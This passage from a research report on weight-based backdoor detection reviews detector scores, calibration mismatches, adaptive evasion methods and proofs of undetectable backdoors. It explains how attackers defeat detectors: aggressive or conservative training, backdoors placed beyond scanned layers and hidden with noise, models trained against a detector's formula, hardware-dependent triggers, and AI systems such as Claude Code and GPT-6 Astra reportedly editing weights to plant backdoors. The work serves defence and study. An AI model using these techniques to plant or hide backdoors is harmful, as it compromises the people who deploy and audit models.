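| 18 | Malware detection | 61 MB | 0.72 | Not reported |

Model size alone does not explain these scores. ICSI's method did well on the question-answering models, the largest in the table, and much worse on the round 18 malware detectors, which were about a tenth of the size. The number of labelled models does not explain the round 13 score either, since that round had 121 and the question-answering round had 120.

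The mismatch between the labelled and hidden models is a more likely cause of the failure in round 13. The linear classifier also failed in that round, although it had done well on the object detectors in round 10.

The choice of method also matters. In round 11, SRI's network scored 0.68, while the linear classifier scored 0.99. SRI's researchers suspected that they had lost useful information by ignoring the order of the layers and reducing the weights to histograms. In round 12, a version that read the raw weights raised their AUC from 0.67 to 0.80, but it needed too much memory for larger networks.

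Some detectors ranked the models fairly well but were badly wrong about how likely each one was to have a backdoor. TrojAI first scored detectors by average cross-entropy, where lower is better. For each model, this is −ln p, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. Giving the correct answer a probability of only 1% scores 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can greatly worsen the average.

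In round 18, ICSI's method had an average cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than answering "50%" every time, although its AUC was above chance. The linear classifier had an AUC of 0.89 in round 16, but its cross-entropy was 0.69. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and the organisers eventually made AUC the main measure because they cared more about telling the two kinds of model apart. But AUC does not show whether a threshold chosen on the labelled models will work on new ones.

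### Large models with few references

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when a reference set is available, because the marks of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex models. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew larger.

The most direct evidence on size comes from ICSI, which compared networks of different sizes on one data set with one type of trigger. Detection accuracy was lower for larger networks, but ICSI's researchers warned that size might not be the only cause. A larger network produces more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting. The networks also had different architectures, and a backdoor may be easier to see in some than in others.

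There is less evidence for large language models. The chapter on weight analysis gives no scores for the language-model rounds, so it does not show how far performance fell. Those rounds also combined large models with very few examples. In one round, the models averaged 12.7 GB, more than 20 times the size of the question-answering models, and teams had only 12 labelled models to learn from. A detector might have failed there because of the size, the shortage of examples or both. Lelle's comparison of adapters at two model sizes has a similar weakness, with only four clean adapters at each size.

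The language-model rounds should have suited weight analysis in one respect, because the organisers fine-tuned all of the models from existing ones. Training these models from scratch would have cost too much. The organisers considered fine-tuned models significantly easier to inspect, so they trained other models from scratch whenever they could to make the problem harder.

### Training the backdoor harder or more gently

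An attacker can defeat a detector just by changing how intensively they train the model, even with the same architecture, task and trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* tested this on RoBERTa-base, an older language model, fine-tuned either to classify sentiment or to detect hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

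The backdoors were trained at three intensities. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Attack success rate reached 70% |
| Moderate | 3% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Attack success rate reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | After 200 epochs |

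Only one of the three detectors in the study, the Meta Classifier, was weight-based. It was adapted from the winning entry in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. It feeds the minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation of each layer's weights to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The researchers built it from 100 models trained with settings typical of TrojAI, half of them backdoored. The other two detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion, so they have to run the model.

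The Meta Classifier, PICCOLO and DBS all did reasonably well on an existing set of 140 TrojAI models. The Meta Classifier correctly identified every clean model and 69% of the backdoored ones. PICCOLO identified 96% of the clean models and 81% of the backdoored ones, and DBS identified 83% and 69%.

The researchers then tested every combination of two data sets, three triggers and three detectors. Both aggressive and conservative training made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations. In some of the others, detection rates could hardly fall, since PICCOLO detected almost none of the sentiment backdoors even after moderate training. Aggressive training worked better against the Meta Classifier and DBS, and conservative training worked better against PICCOLO. On the hate-speech data, the share of backdoored models that the Meta Classifier detected fell from 100% to 0%.

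Aggressive training helps a backdoor escape a detector that reads the weights, even though it changes the weights more. When the researchers plotted the Meta Classifier's layer statistics, the aggressively trained models were far from the backdoored models used to train the classifier, which had been made with ordinary settings. They didn't resemble ordinary clean models either, so the classifier's training did not determine which label they should get.

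Trigger inversion failed for other reasons. In one case, conservative training lowered the model's confidence in the target label, so even the real trigger scored poorly in the search, with a loss of about 5.0 compared with 0.6 after moderate training. Aggressive training made the model respond to the exact trigger but not to similar inputs, so the search had almost nothing to guide it.

The researchers treated these settings as a way for an attacker to evade detection, but an attacker who had never heard of the detector might choose them too. The researchers suggested adding models trained at different intensities to the calibration set, but did not test this. The experiment was small. It used one base model and two data sets, and included no model of the size now in common use.

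The study measured only missed backdoors and did not report how the detectors judged clean models trained aggressively or conservatively. A detector that flagged any model whose weights look unlike those in the clean sample could catch the backdoors in aggressively trained models, but it could also flag clean models whose developers used unusual settings.

### Clean models flagged after a change of learning rate

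Khilar found this second kind of error in a detector built from the trigger-recovery method. For each suspect, the detector takes the highest standardised score of any token in the scanned layers. It flags the suspect if that score exceeds the highest score among clean fine-tunes held out to set the threshold. At first it flagged no clean models, but those models all had the same training recipe.

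Khilar then tested models trained with other learning rates. Two of six clean models exceeded the threshold, scoring 1.06 and 1.05 times its value. Both had the same kind of training as the others, but at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

Smaller changes probably gave higher scores because the method uses a clean fine-tune as its reference. Suppose fine-tuning normally changes a layer's response to some word by 9 or 10 units in the same direction. Subtracting a reference that changed by 10 from a normal clean model that changed by 9 leaves a difference of 1. A clean model trained more slowly might have changed by only 2.25, leaving a difference of 7.75, which looks abnormal even though the model has just learned less. Khilar gives a similar explanation for the extreme scores of layers that an attacker has not trained at all.

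The solution was to rescale the changes before comparing them. For each part of the network it scans, the detector scales the suspect's change from the base model so that its overall size matches the median for clean fine-tunes. In the example, multiplying 2.25 by four gives 9, and the difference is 1 again.

After rescaling, the detector flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every backdoored model in the test. The score of one model trained at twice the usual learning rate fell from 23 times the threshold to 11 times. These results are good evidence that the mismatch caused the two errors, but six clean models are too few to show that the false positive rate is now low.

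Rescaling corrects only a difference in overall size. A recipe that changes some layers much more than others, or changes the weights in different directions, could still produce false positives.

In an earlier test, Khilar calibrated the method on clean fine-tunes trained on an unrelated task, and it still recovered a trigger word for each of the six trigger phrases. For this method, the calibration models' training recipe may matter more than their task.

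### Which mismatches researchers have measured

An inspector can meet at least five kinds of mismatch, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

| How the suspect differs | Measured or inferred? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown training recipe | Measured | Missed backdoors after aggressive or conservative training, and false positives at a low learning rate |
| No reference model | Measured for the linear classifier | AUC up to 0.07 lower |
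| New architecture | Mostly inferred | Clean fine-tunes vary more for some base models than for others |
| Larger model | Measured, but mixed with other causes | Falling scores in ICSI's comparison and in Lelle's adapters |
| Several merged fine-tunes | Inferred | Merging shrinks and mixes the weight changes |

The lack of a reference model had a limited effect in the TrojAI rounds. When Huster and colleagues left out the subtraction, the linear classifier's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 for the object detectors in round 10 and from 0.99 to 0.97 for image classifiers, and it did not change in either reinforcement-learning round. But their classifier still had 120 to 288 labelled models to learn from in each of these rounds. Khilar's method, by contrast, cannot work without the base model.

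Many detectors cannot be applied to a new architecture at all, because a classifier trained on the layers of one network has no matching inputs for another. Where a detector can run, its threshold may be wrong. Khilar measured how much the weights changed in clean fine-tunes of three base models, relative to the median for each base model. The changes ranged from 0.96 to 1.05 times the median in SmolLM2, but from 0.60 to 1.27 times in Qwen. These ranges suggest that the lower limit of 0.77 Khilar derived from the SmolLM2 models would reject some normal layers in clean Qwen models, though Khilar set a separate limit for each base model.

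Merging means combining the weight changes from several fine-tunes of the same base, often by averaging them:

W_merged = W_base + (ΔW_1 + ΔW_2 + ΔW_3) / 3

If only the first fine-tune has a backdoor, its weight changes appear in the merged model at a third of their original size, mixed with the changes from two other tasks. A detector calibrated on single fine-tunes might miss the backdoor. Rescaling could restore the overall size of the changes but not separate them. A clean merge might also look abnormal, because its pattern of changes differs from those in the calibration models.

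Reese and colleagues similarly warn that compressing a model, by pruning it or rounding its weights, could mimic or obscure the marks of a backdoor. For both merging and compression, a useful test would also have to measure whether the backdoor still works afterwards, since its trace in the weights can remain after it stops working.

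## Which attackers escape, and what access do they need?

The failures in the previous section often happened without anyone trying to fool the detector. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and plans around it, can cause such failures on purpose. How easily they can do this depends on what they control. Some attackers can only add pictures to a data set, without direct access to the weights. An attacker who supplies the program that runs the model may not need to change the weights at all.

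### Poisoning the data

An attacker who can only poison data needs little knowledge of the victim's model, but can't test the finished weights against a detector and try again. The attacker chooses only the trigger and the number of poisoned examples.

An attacker can defeat a particular rule just by choosing a suitable trigger. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Xu and Koffas tested, channel pruning barely affected two data-only attacks, Narcissus and Adap-Blend, the second of which kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.6%. Before pruning, the two attacked networks had clean accuracies of 93.6% and 92.7%, slightly below the 94.8% of a clean network in the same study.

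Neither Narcissus nor Adap-Blend survived every defence. FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that corrects unusually large weights, cut their ASRs to 24% and 22%. Each of the 12 attacks in the study fell below 60% ASR against at least one of the nine removal methods. A data-only attacker can therefore get past one defence, perhaps by luck, but has no way to prepare for all of them.

### Controlling the training

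An attacker who trains the model can design the backdoor to evade detection. Xu and Koffas designed one such attack, Grond, to be hard to detect in a network's parameters. It had an attack success rate of 98.0% and a clean accuracy of 93.4% when the attacker poisoned 5% of the data. The researchers trained 20 networks with Grond backdoors at each of three poisoning rates and ran five detectors on them. No detector flagged more than 5 of the 20 at any rate, and two flagged none at all.

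All five detectors run the model, so these results provide little evidence about weight-based detection. Channel pruning is more relevant, and it lowered Grond's attack success rate by only about ten percentage points. But during training Grond suppresses neurons using nearly the same measure of sensitivity that channel pruning uses afterwards, so the attack was in effect trained against this defence. Xu and Koffas did not try the final-layer test or a classifier trained on the weights of other networks.

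There is stronger evidence that Grond's backdoor is hard to isolate. Deleting the neurons that reacted most to the trigger had removed ten older backdoors with little harm, but doing the same to Grond lowered accuracy on clean inputs because the backdoor shared neurons with the normal task.

### An attacker who knows the formula

The most informative tests of adaptive attackers come from Khilar, who attacked his own defence. His method inspects the early layers of a fine-tuned language model and picks out the word whose score is furthest above normal. Each attacker in the table controls the fine-tuning. The last column gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the resulting backdoor.

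| What the attacker did | Trigger word recovered | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to evade the method | 14 of 14 | About 100% |
| Avoided some of the scanned layers | 12 of 14 | About 100% |
| Also disguised those layers with clean training | 10 of 12 | 98–100% on GPT-2 |
| Put the backdoor beyond the scan, disguised with noise | 0 of 8 | 100% |
| Put the backdoor beyond the scan, disguised with a clean fine-tune's changes | 0 of 8 | 77% on average |
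| Trained the model to lower the method's score | 0 of 2 | 100% |

When the attacker avoided some of the scanned layers, the evidence moved to other scanned layers. The trigger ranked in the thousands in the layers the attacker left alone, but it ranked first in layers 6 and 8, which the scan also covers. Both misses were for the phrase "Pelican dossier", where the method returned "hawk" or "folder" instead. It missed the same two models after the attacker disguised the untouched layers, so the second and third rows of the table are closer to one result than two. These rows also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Khilar chose the scan's range after seeing where this attack left its evidence.

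An attacker can escape the method by placing a disguised backdoor in layers above those it scans. The method failed on all 16 models of this kind. The paper concludes that this evasion destroys the backdoor about half the time, but its measurements show this for only one of the two disguises. Copying the changes from a clean fine-tune into the untouched layers ruined or weakened 4 of 8 backdoors. Adding random noise of the same size harmed none, so an attacker would use noise and keep the backdoor intact.

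Khilar's explanation is that a coherent set of changes from another fine-tune shifts the later layers' inputs away from those the layers are adapted to, while noise of equal size does not. A defender might catch the noise with a separate check for changes with no structure, since noise looks less like real fine-tuning than the copied changes do. Nobody has tested such a check against these models, and an attacker who knew about it could look for a better disguise.

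The last attacker in the table knows the formula and trains the model to score low on it. This requires no secrets, because the formula and the base model are both public. Khilar trained eight models this way, one for each combination of two trigger phrases and four evasion strengths. The method did not identify the trigger in any of them, while the ASR stayed at 100% and clean accuracy at 88%, the same as without the evasion. With only one run per combination, and an effect that did not increase steadily with strength, the experiment shows that the evasion can work but not how reliable it is.

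A detector can flag a model as backdoored without identifying the trigger. In a test of 50 suspect models, Khilar's yes-or-no detector flagged every backdoored one, including some whose attackers had avoided or disguised the scanned layers. He does not list the models trained against the formula among the 50.

### First at one site, but not overall

In all eight models trained against the formula, the trigger still ranked first somewhere. Khilar calls the attention or MLP part of a layer a site. Since the method keeps only each word's highest score, a word can come first at one site and still lose to a word with a higher score elsewhere, as in this invented example:

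| Word | Score at site A | Score at site B | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| river | 1.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| window | 0.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The trigger word scores far above the other words at site A, but "river" and "window" rank above it overall because scores at site B run higher. Real sites differ much more. A clean model's highest score was 0.9 at the quietest site and 14.7 at the noisiest. The attacker only had to lower the trigger's score enough for words from noisy sites to rank above it.

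The same problem explains why extending the scan to more layers did not catch the backdoors outside its original range. In one of those models, the trigger ranked first when Khilar scanned only layers 14, 16 and 18, but it ranked below words from other sites when he scanned every layer from 0 to 20.

Khilar tried to correct for this by dividing each site's scores by the highest score that a clean model produces there, but recovery of ordinary backdoors fell from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8. The sites with high clean scores are often the ones that fine-tuning changes most, and the trigger leaves its evidence at those same sites, so dividing shrinks the evidence along with the clean scores. The divisor was also unreliable, because two clean models could differ by a factor of two or three at the same site.

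Another remedy is to report the top word from every site. The standard scan has ten sites, so the inspector would get up to ten candidates instead of one. Khilar says this would have found the trigger in all eight models. But for one of the two phrases, "Quartz ledger", the site where the trigger ranked first was in layer 12, outside the standard scan. To find it this way, the inspector would have to scan more sites and so consider more candidates, although the word stayed among the top eight in the combined ranking.

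Khilar did not measure what a longer list would do to the false positive rate. A clean model also has a top word at every site, so the list is never empty, and the inspector needs some further test to decide whether any word on it is suspicious. Suppose that a word from a clean model has a 1% chance of failing that test. With ten independent words, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

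so the inspector would wrongly flag almost one clean model in ten. Neighbouring sites often agree, which would make the real figure lower. To bring it back to 1% with independent words, the inspector would have to allow each word only about a 0.1% chance of failing, and the stricter test would miss more real triggers.

### Who decides where to look?

Before Khilar used a fixed scan, three versions of the method used the suspect model's own weight changes to choose which layers to read. Two of these three rules failed and the third nearly did, even though a layer that fine-tuning barely changed seems unlikely to contain much evidence.

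| Rule for choosing layers | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the earliest layers that changed | 6 of 8 when the attacker left early layers untouched | 0 of 10 when the attacker filled those layers with harmless changes |
| Skip layers that changed much less than in clean fine-tunes | 6 of 8 against harmless changes | 0 of 8 when the attacker gave the changes a normal size |
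| Skip layers that changed much less than the suspect's other layers | 4 of 4 at every level of disguise | No failure in this test, but a margin of only 4% |

The second rule also failed when nobody was trying to evade it. Models trained at a low learning rate had changed so little that the rule skipped every layer and returned nothing. Collecting more clean fine-tunes made the rule weaker, because its limit depended on the smallest change in any of them, so a new model could lower the limit but never raise it. The longer the attacker trained the disguised layers, the closer they came to the third rule's limit. Khilar expects more training to defeat that rule but has not tried it.

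The attacker produces the suspect network's weights, so if a defender uses the sizes of those weights to decide where to look, the attacker can steer the search away from the backdoor by making a harmless layer look important or an important one look harmless. A defender should therefore choose where to look before seeing the suspect network, or at least let it influence the choice as little as possible.

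Khilar's final rule nearly does this. It always reads the same early layers, skips any that are exactly unchanged, and moves to later layers only if all of them are unchanged. The attacker can exploit that exception by filling the early layers with noise, which keeps the rule from moving on. When the backdoor was beyond the early layers, the rule recovered 4 of 8 triggers if those layers were untouched, but none once the attacker had added the noise.

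An attacker who knows the limits of a fixed scan can put the backdoor outside them. The evidence that a fixed scan beats the other rules is not independent, because Khilar compared them partly on the models that had led him to choose it. But the general point that attackers can exploit their knowledge of a rule doesn't depend on that comparison, since he broke two of the rules by adjusting exactly what they measured.

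### Editing the finished weights

Some attackers insert backdoors without training the network. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did this by changing the weights of already trained image classifiers by hand. They needed full access to the network and 50 to 250 sample images, but not the training data. The backdoors had attack success rates of 96% or more and lowered clean accuracy by at most about three percentage points. The edited networks were hard to tell from clean ones using a statistical search for outlying weights.

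The researchers describe that search as what a "naive defender" might do. A classifier trained on many edited and clean networks would be a harder test. Hong and colleagues still doubt that any defence can stop every backdoor of this kind, because an attacker who knows the defence can edit the network to evade it. They compare the problem to finding unknown malicious code in a compiled program, which is a plausible analogy but not a proof.

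Editing weights by hand does not necessarily hide a backdoor. One attack that Xu and Koffas tested edits a single path of neurons through the network. Its attack success rate was 100%, but the network's clean accuracy was 89.0%, the lowest of the 12 attacks. Channel pruning then cut the success rate to 9.6% with no noticeable further loss of accuracy.

Editing the weights of a large language model takes expertise, but in November 2026 several papers reported that AI systems can do some or all of the work. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) changed fewer than ten neurons to make computer-operating models issue an attacker's command when the input contained a trigger. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the core idea in February. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the attack success rate was at least 98.8%, and the command never appeared in tests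 without the trigger. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the success rate was between 51.0% and 83.7%, depending on how many examples the attacker used.

The small number of neurons also made the edit easier to find. An AI agent built a detector that worked without a reference model and flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. That false positive rate is high for anyone who screens thousands of models, so Zeng and colleagues also recommend comparing a model with the base that its publisher declares. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, while this attack makes large changes to a few sets of weights.

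Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five general-purpose language models a target network's weights and a plain-language description of the backdoor, but no training data and no way to run the target. All five backdoored a small digit classifier, but only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets. On the third, a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that sorts news articles, the attack success rate reached 100% and clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.5%. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which a language model received a checkpoint, a few labelled examples and a rule in plain words, and had to work out which weights to edit.

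Wang and colleagues studied whether such edits work, not whether a detector would find them, but their counts of changed weights suggest when comparing a model with an earlier version would help. Astra's edit to the news classifier changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total. An inspector with the exact model Astra started from could list every one. But that model was itself a fine-tune and differed from the public base in more than 99.99% of its weights, so an inspector with only the public base would have to pick out the edit from about 494 million other changes. When Astra edited the public base directly, the 352,228 weights it changed would be the only differences.

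### Leaving the weights out of it

A weight file is a list of numbers. The model's output also depends on the program that combines those numbers, how precisely that program stores the results, and the hardware it runs on.

The program can contain the whole backdoor. *A Backdoor Attack Scheme with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2024) added a connection to an already trained image classifier. The connection responds to a pattern that changes each pixel value by at most one brightness level. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 81% to 73% when the images in one of the ten classes carried the trigger. One class contributes only about eight points to the total, so the network must have misclassified nearly all of those images.

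A backdoor built into a network's architecture needs no change to the trained weights, so even a perfect weight-based detector would miss it. The attacker does need the victim to load the altered architecture. Loading the weights into a trusted copy of the standard architecture removes the backdoor, and anyone who reads the program may notice the connection the attacker added. Attacks that flip bits in a computer's memory can also escape inspection, because the file on disk can be clean when the inspector scans it while the copy that runs has a backdoor.

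Hardware matters because computers round numbers as they add them, and different chips may add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. These differences are normally harmless, but an attacker who can adjust the weights can make the model's decision depend on them.

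*Weight2Shell* (November 2026), from the security company CertiK, demonstrated a backdoor that depended on the hardware running the model. The language model could run commands through a coding assistant. When it ran on a Mac, the greeting "hello Mr Andersen" made the assistant open the Calculator app. When it ran on an NVIDIA A100 processor, the same greeting got only a polite reply. The two weight files had identical hashes, and the model contained no check for the name of the device. CertiK had started from a small difference in arithmetic: when doubling 4,096 extremely small numbers, the Mac's graphics software returned zero every time, while the A100 gave the correct answers.

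Other researchers had shown the effect earlier in the year. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), attacks on three kinds of image network succeeded 76% to 100% of the time on different NVIDIA processors when the networks used 16-bit numbers. The layer the attacker changes doesn't itself have to give different results on different machines, so an inspector can't limit the search to layers that do. *FloatDoor* (2026) extended the idea to Qwen3 language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and to platforms that included Google's TPUs and processors from Intel and Apple.

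These attackers need control of the weights and must know what hardware the victim will use. They can fool an auditor who tests the model on a different machine, even if the auditor uses trigger inversion. Weight inspection has an advantage here because the file is the same on every machine, and the attacker's changes to the weights may have left a mark. But the weights alone can't show which of two machines will run the malicious command. CertiK advises auditing a model on the system where it will run.

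## Can a backdoor be provably invisible in the weights?

The attackers in the previous section each beat a particular detector, and a better detector might have caught them. Cryptographers have proved that, for some networks, an attacker can beat every possible detector, including those not yet invented, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe. The proofs cover attackers who choose the weights or the random numbers used to generate them, but not attackers who can only poison the training data.

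### Undetectability as a guessing game

The definition takes the form of a game. A referee flips a coin and hands the detector a clean model on heads or a backdoored one on tails. The detector's designer may know exactly how the attack works, but not the attacker's secret random choices. The detector must say which kind of model it has received, and its advantage is

advantage = |2 · P(correct answer) − 1|

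A detector's advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. It equals the share of backdoored models the detector flags minus its false positive rate, so a detector that flags 60% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5. A backdoor is undetectable if every detector's advantage is close to 0, meaning that each detector flags clean models about as often as backdoored ones.

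Computational undetectability applies only to efficient detectors, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. A detector that could run for billions of years might still succeed. Statistical undetectability applies to every detector, however long it runs, and requires clean and backdoored models to have nearly the same probability distribution. Total variation distance measures the difference as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of models. No detector's advantage can exceed this distance. If it is 0.05, a detector that flags 80% of backdoored models must flag at least 75% of clean ones, and no suspicion score can have an AUC above about 0.55.

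The result also depends on the detector's access to the model. A detector with query access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. If it has the full weights, it can both inspect the parameters and run the model, so a proof of undetectability in this case rules out trigger inversion and activation analysis as well as weight-based detection.

The main proofs are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

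| Result | Networks | What the detector sees | Which detectors fail | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Outputs only | Efficient ones | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer of random weights | Full weights | Efficient ones | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Full weights | Efficient ones | Sparse PCA is hard |
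| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Full weights | All | None for undetectability |

### Secrets in random weights

The signature result uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier and uses part of each input as the signature. If the signature is valid, the attacker can choose the output. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), no efficient detector that can only query the classifier can distinguish it from the original.

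Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker, so an inspector with the weights might well recognise it. The inspector still could not efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor.

Their result for the full weights covers random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)) )

The numbers g_i and b_i are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights w_i. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a faint periodic pattern along one secret direction. Adding that secret vector to an input flips the sign of every cosine and therefore the classification. An efficient detector for this pattern could also be used to solve lattice problems, whose difficulty is the basis of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The proof holds even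 if the detector is given the training data and the random numbers.

Most networks in use are different because training changes all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They also conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, which goes beyond what they proved for detectors with access to the full weights.

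Bogdanov and colleagues also object that in the cosine network, someone without the secret can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well as the attacker's, so the secret gives the attacker no extra power. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that for an input of d numbers, the attacker needs changes of only about d^ε, for a small ε, while naturally occurring adversarial examples need much larger changes of about √d. But √d is a general upper limit, and much smaller changes may be enough to fool a particular network.

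### A sparse secret in high-dimensional noise

The proof for pretrained image classifiers relies on a problem called sparse PCA. A detector receives t lists of d numbers each. In one case, the numbers are independent random noise with a variance of 1. In the other, the lists also vary along a secret direction v that involves only k of the d positions. In symbols, the detector must distinguish

N(0, I) from N(0, I + θ · v vᵀ)

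where N denotes a bell-curve distribution, I means independent noise of equal size in every position, and θ is the extra variance along v.

Anyone who knows v can check whether the lists' dot products with it have a variance of about 1 or about 1 + θ. Without v, the detector has to search, and if d is 512 and k is 22, there are more than 10³⁸ ways to choose the positions. Looking for the direction in which the lists vary most can fail when there are only a few lists, because even pure noise then varies a lot in some direction by chance. Ten lists of 512 numbers typically have a direction with an apparent variance above 60, which would hide a secret with a θ of 5. Researchers believe that no efficient method works when θ is well below k · √(log d / t), but nobody has proved this.

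A pretrained network's weights are not random noise, so the problem does not apply to them directly. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare two altered versions of a clean network. One has faint random noise added to some of its weights, and the other has the same kind of noise plus a component along a secret sparse direction, which carries the trigger's signal to the target class. If θ is small enough, any efficient detector's advantage over random guessing shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, even if the detector has the original network for comparison. The proof doesn't show how wide the layers must be for the two versions to be hard to tell apart.

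The attack was tested on three architectures and three image datasets, with ten networks for each combination. The trigger changed each pixel by at most 24 of 255 levels.

| Images | Network | Clean accuracy, noise only | Clean accuracy, backdoored | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
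| House numbers | Small convolutional | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| House numbers | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Traffic signs | Small convolutional | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| Traffic signs | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The detectors Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had average advantages of 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21, respectively. UNICORN reached 0.50 on two of the nine combinations. Choudhary and colleagues compare the overall average of 0.12 with a baseline of zero for random guessing. But with only ten models of each kind, random guessing would also give a positive average, because the measure is positive whichever kind the detector flags more often. All three detectors search for triggers by running the model, so the experiment did not test detectors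 that read the weights.

The accuracy figures suggest that the proof's guarantee doesn't cover most of these networks. Measuring accuracy is an efficient way to detect a backdoor, so an undetectable one has to leave accuracy unchanged, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 networks with noise alone averaged 86.8% accuracy (standard deviation 0.6 points), while the backdoored ones averaged 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3 points). Anyone who knew what accuracy to expect could flag most of the backdoored networks. Only the vision transformers kept nearly the same accuracy.

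The secret component was also far stronger than the proof allows. In the ResNet-18 networks, k was 22 and θ was at least 419 times k, or about 9,200. With ten altered columns of 512 weights, the proof's limit on θ, k · √(log d / t), is about 17. Choudhary and colleagues respond that the ratio of θ to k did not rise with the width of the layer, which is compatible with a condition on how θ grows as networks get larger. But that doesn't make detection hard at the sizes they tested. An inspector who had the original network could subtract its weights, and a component with a variance of 9,200 should then stand out against noise whose strongest direction has a variance of about 60. Choudhary and colleagues did not test such a detector.

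Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must pass the noised copy as clean, because the copy behaves like the original network (the two agreed on 97% to almost 100% of test images). This follows if a detector has to pass every harmless network. But someone inspecting downloaded networks cares about false positives on the networks that people publish. Honest publishers have little reason to add random noise to finished weights, so the inspector could treat the noise itself as suspicious.

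### Backdoors that no detector can find

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be statistically undetectable in deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that training never changes, reducing n numbers to a much smaller number, m. The later layers stretch or shrink differences between their inputs only within fixed limits. The network's inputs are whole numbers in a fixed range, such as pixel values.

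The backdoor is a secret list of whole numbers, z. Adding z to any input changes the input considerably but barely changes the output, whereas an ordinary trigger is meant to change the output. This backdoor could still do harm, for instance by making a security system treat two very different inputs as the same.

Suppose that a network's first layer computes a single number, 3.1a + 4.7b + 7.9c. Adding 1 to a and b and subtracting 1 from c changes the result by only 3.1 + 4.7 − 7.9 = −0.1. Every layer that strongly compresses its input has such combinations of changes, because it has far more possible inputs than clearly different outputs. No efficient method appears to exist for finding a good combination in a large random matrix, but the attacker generates the matrix in a way that reveals one to them.

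A clean network therefore contains the same kind of secret, and the attacker's only advantage is knowing it. Unlimited computing power does not help the detector, because a detector with that power could find a suitable z in a clean network too.

Leaving out logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between the clean and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n). The attacker's strength, which compares the closest outputs an efficient outsider can find with those the attacker can produce, is at least about

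2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

where β measures how much the later layers can distort differences. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the distance is about 0.1 and the strength is about 10²⁷ divided by β. Compressing the input only fourfold gives a distance of 0.5, which is too large to hide much. The bound on the distance needs no unproven assumption, but the bound on the attacker's strength does.

An ordinary backdoor with a target class cannot be statistically undetectable if clean models have no such trigger. With unlimited time, a detector could try every possible trigger on a set of test inputs and flag any model in which one of them worked. An attacker can therefore make these backdoors computationally undetectable at best.

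### Limits that come from learning and from data

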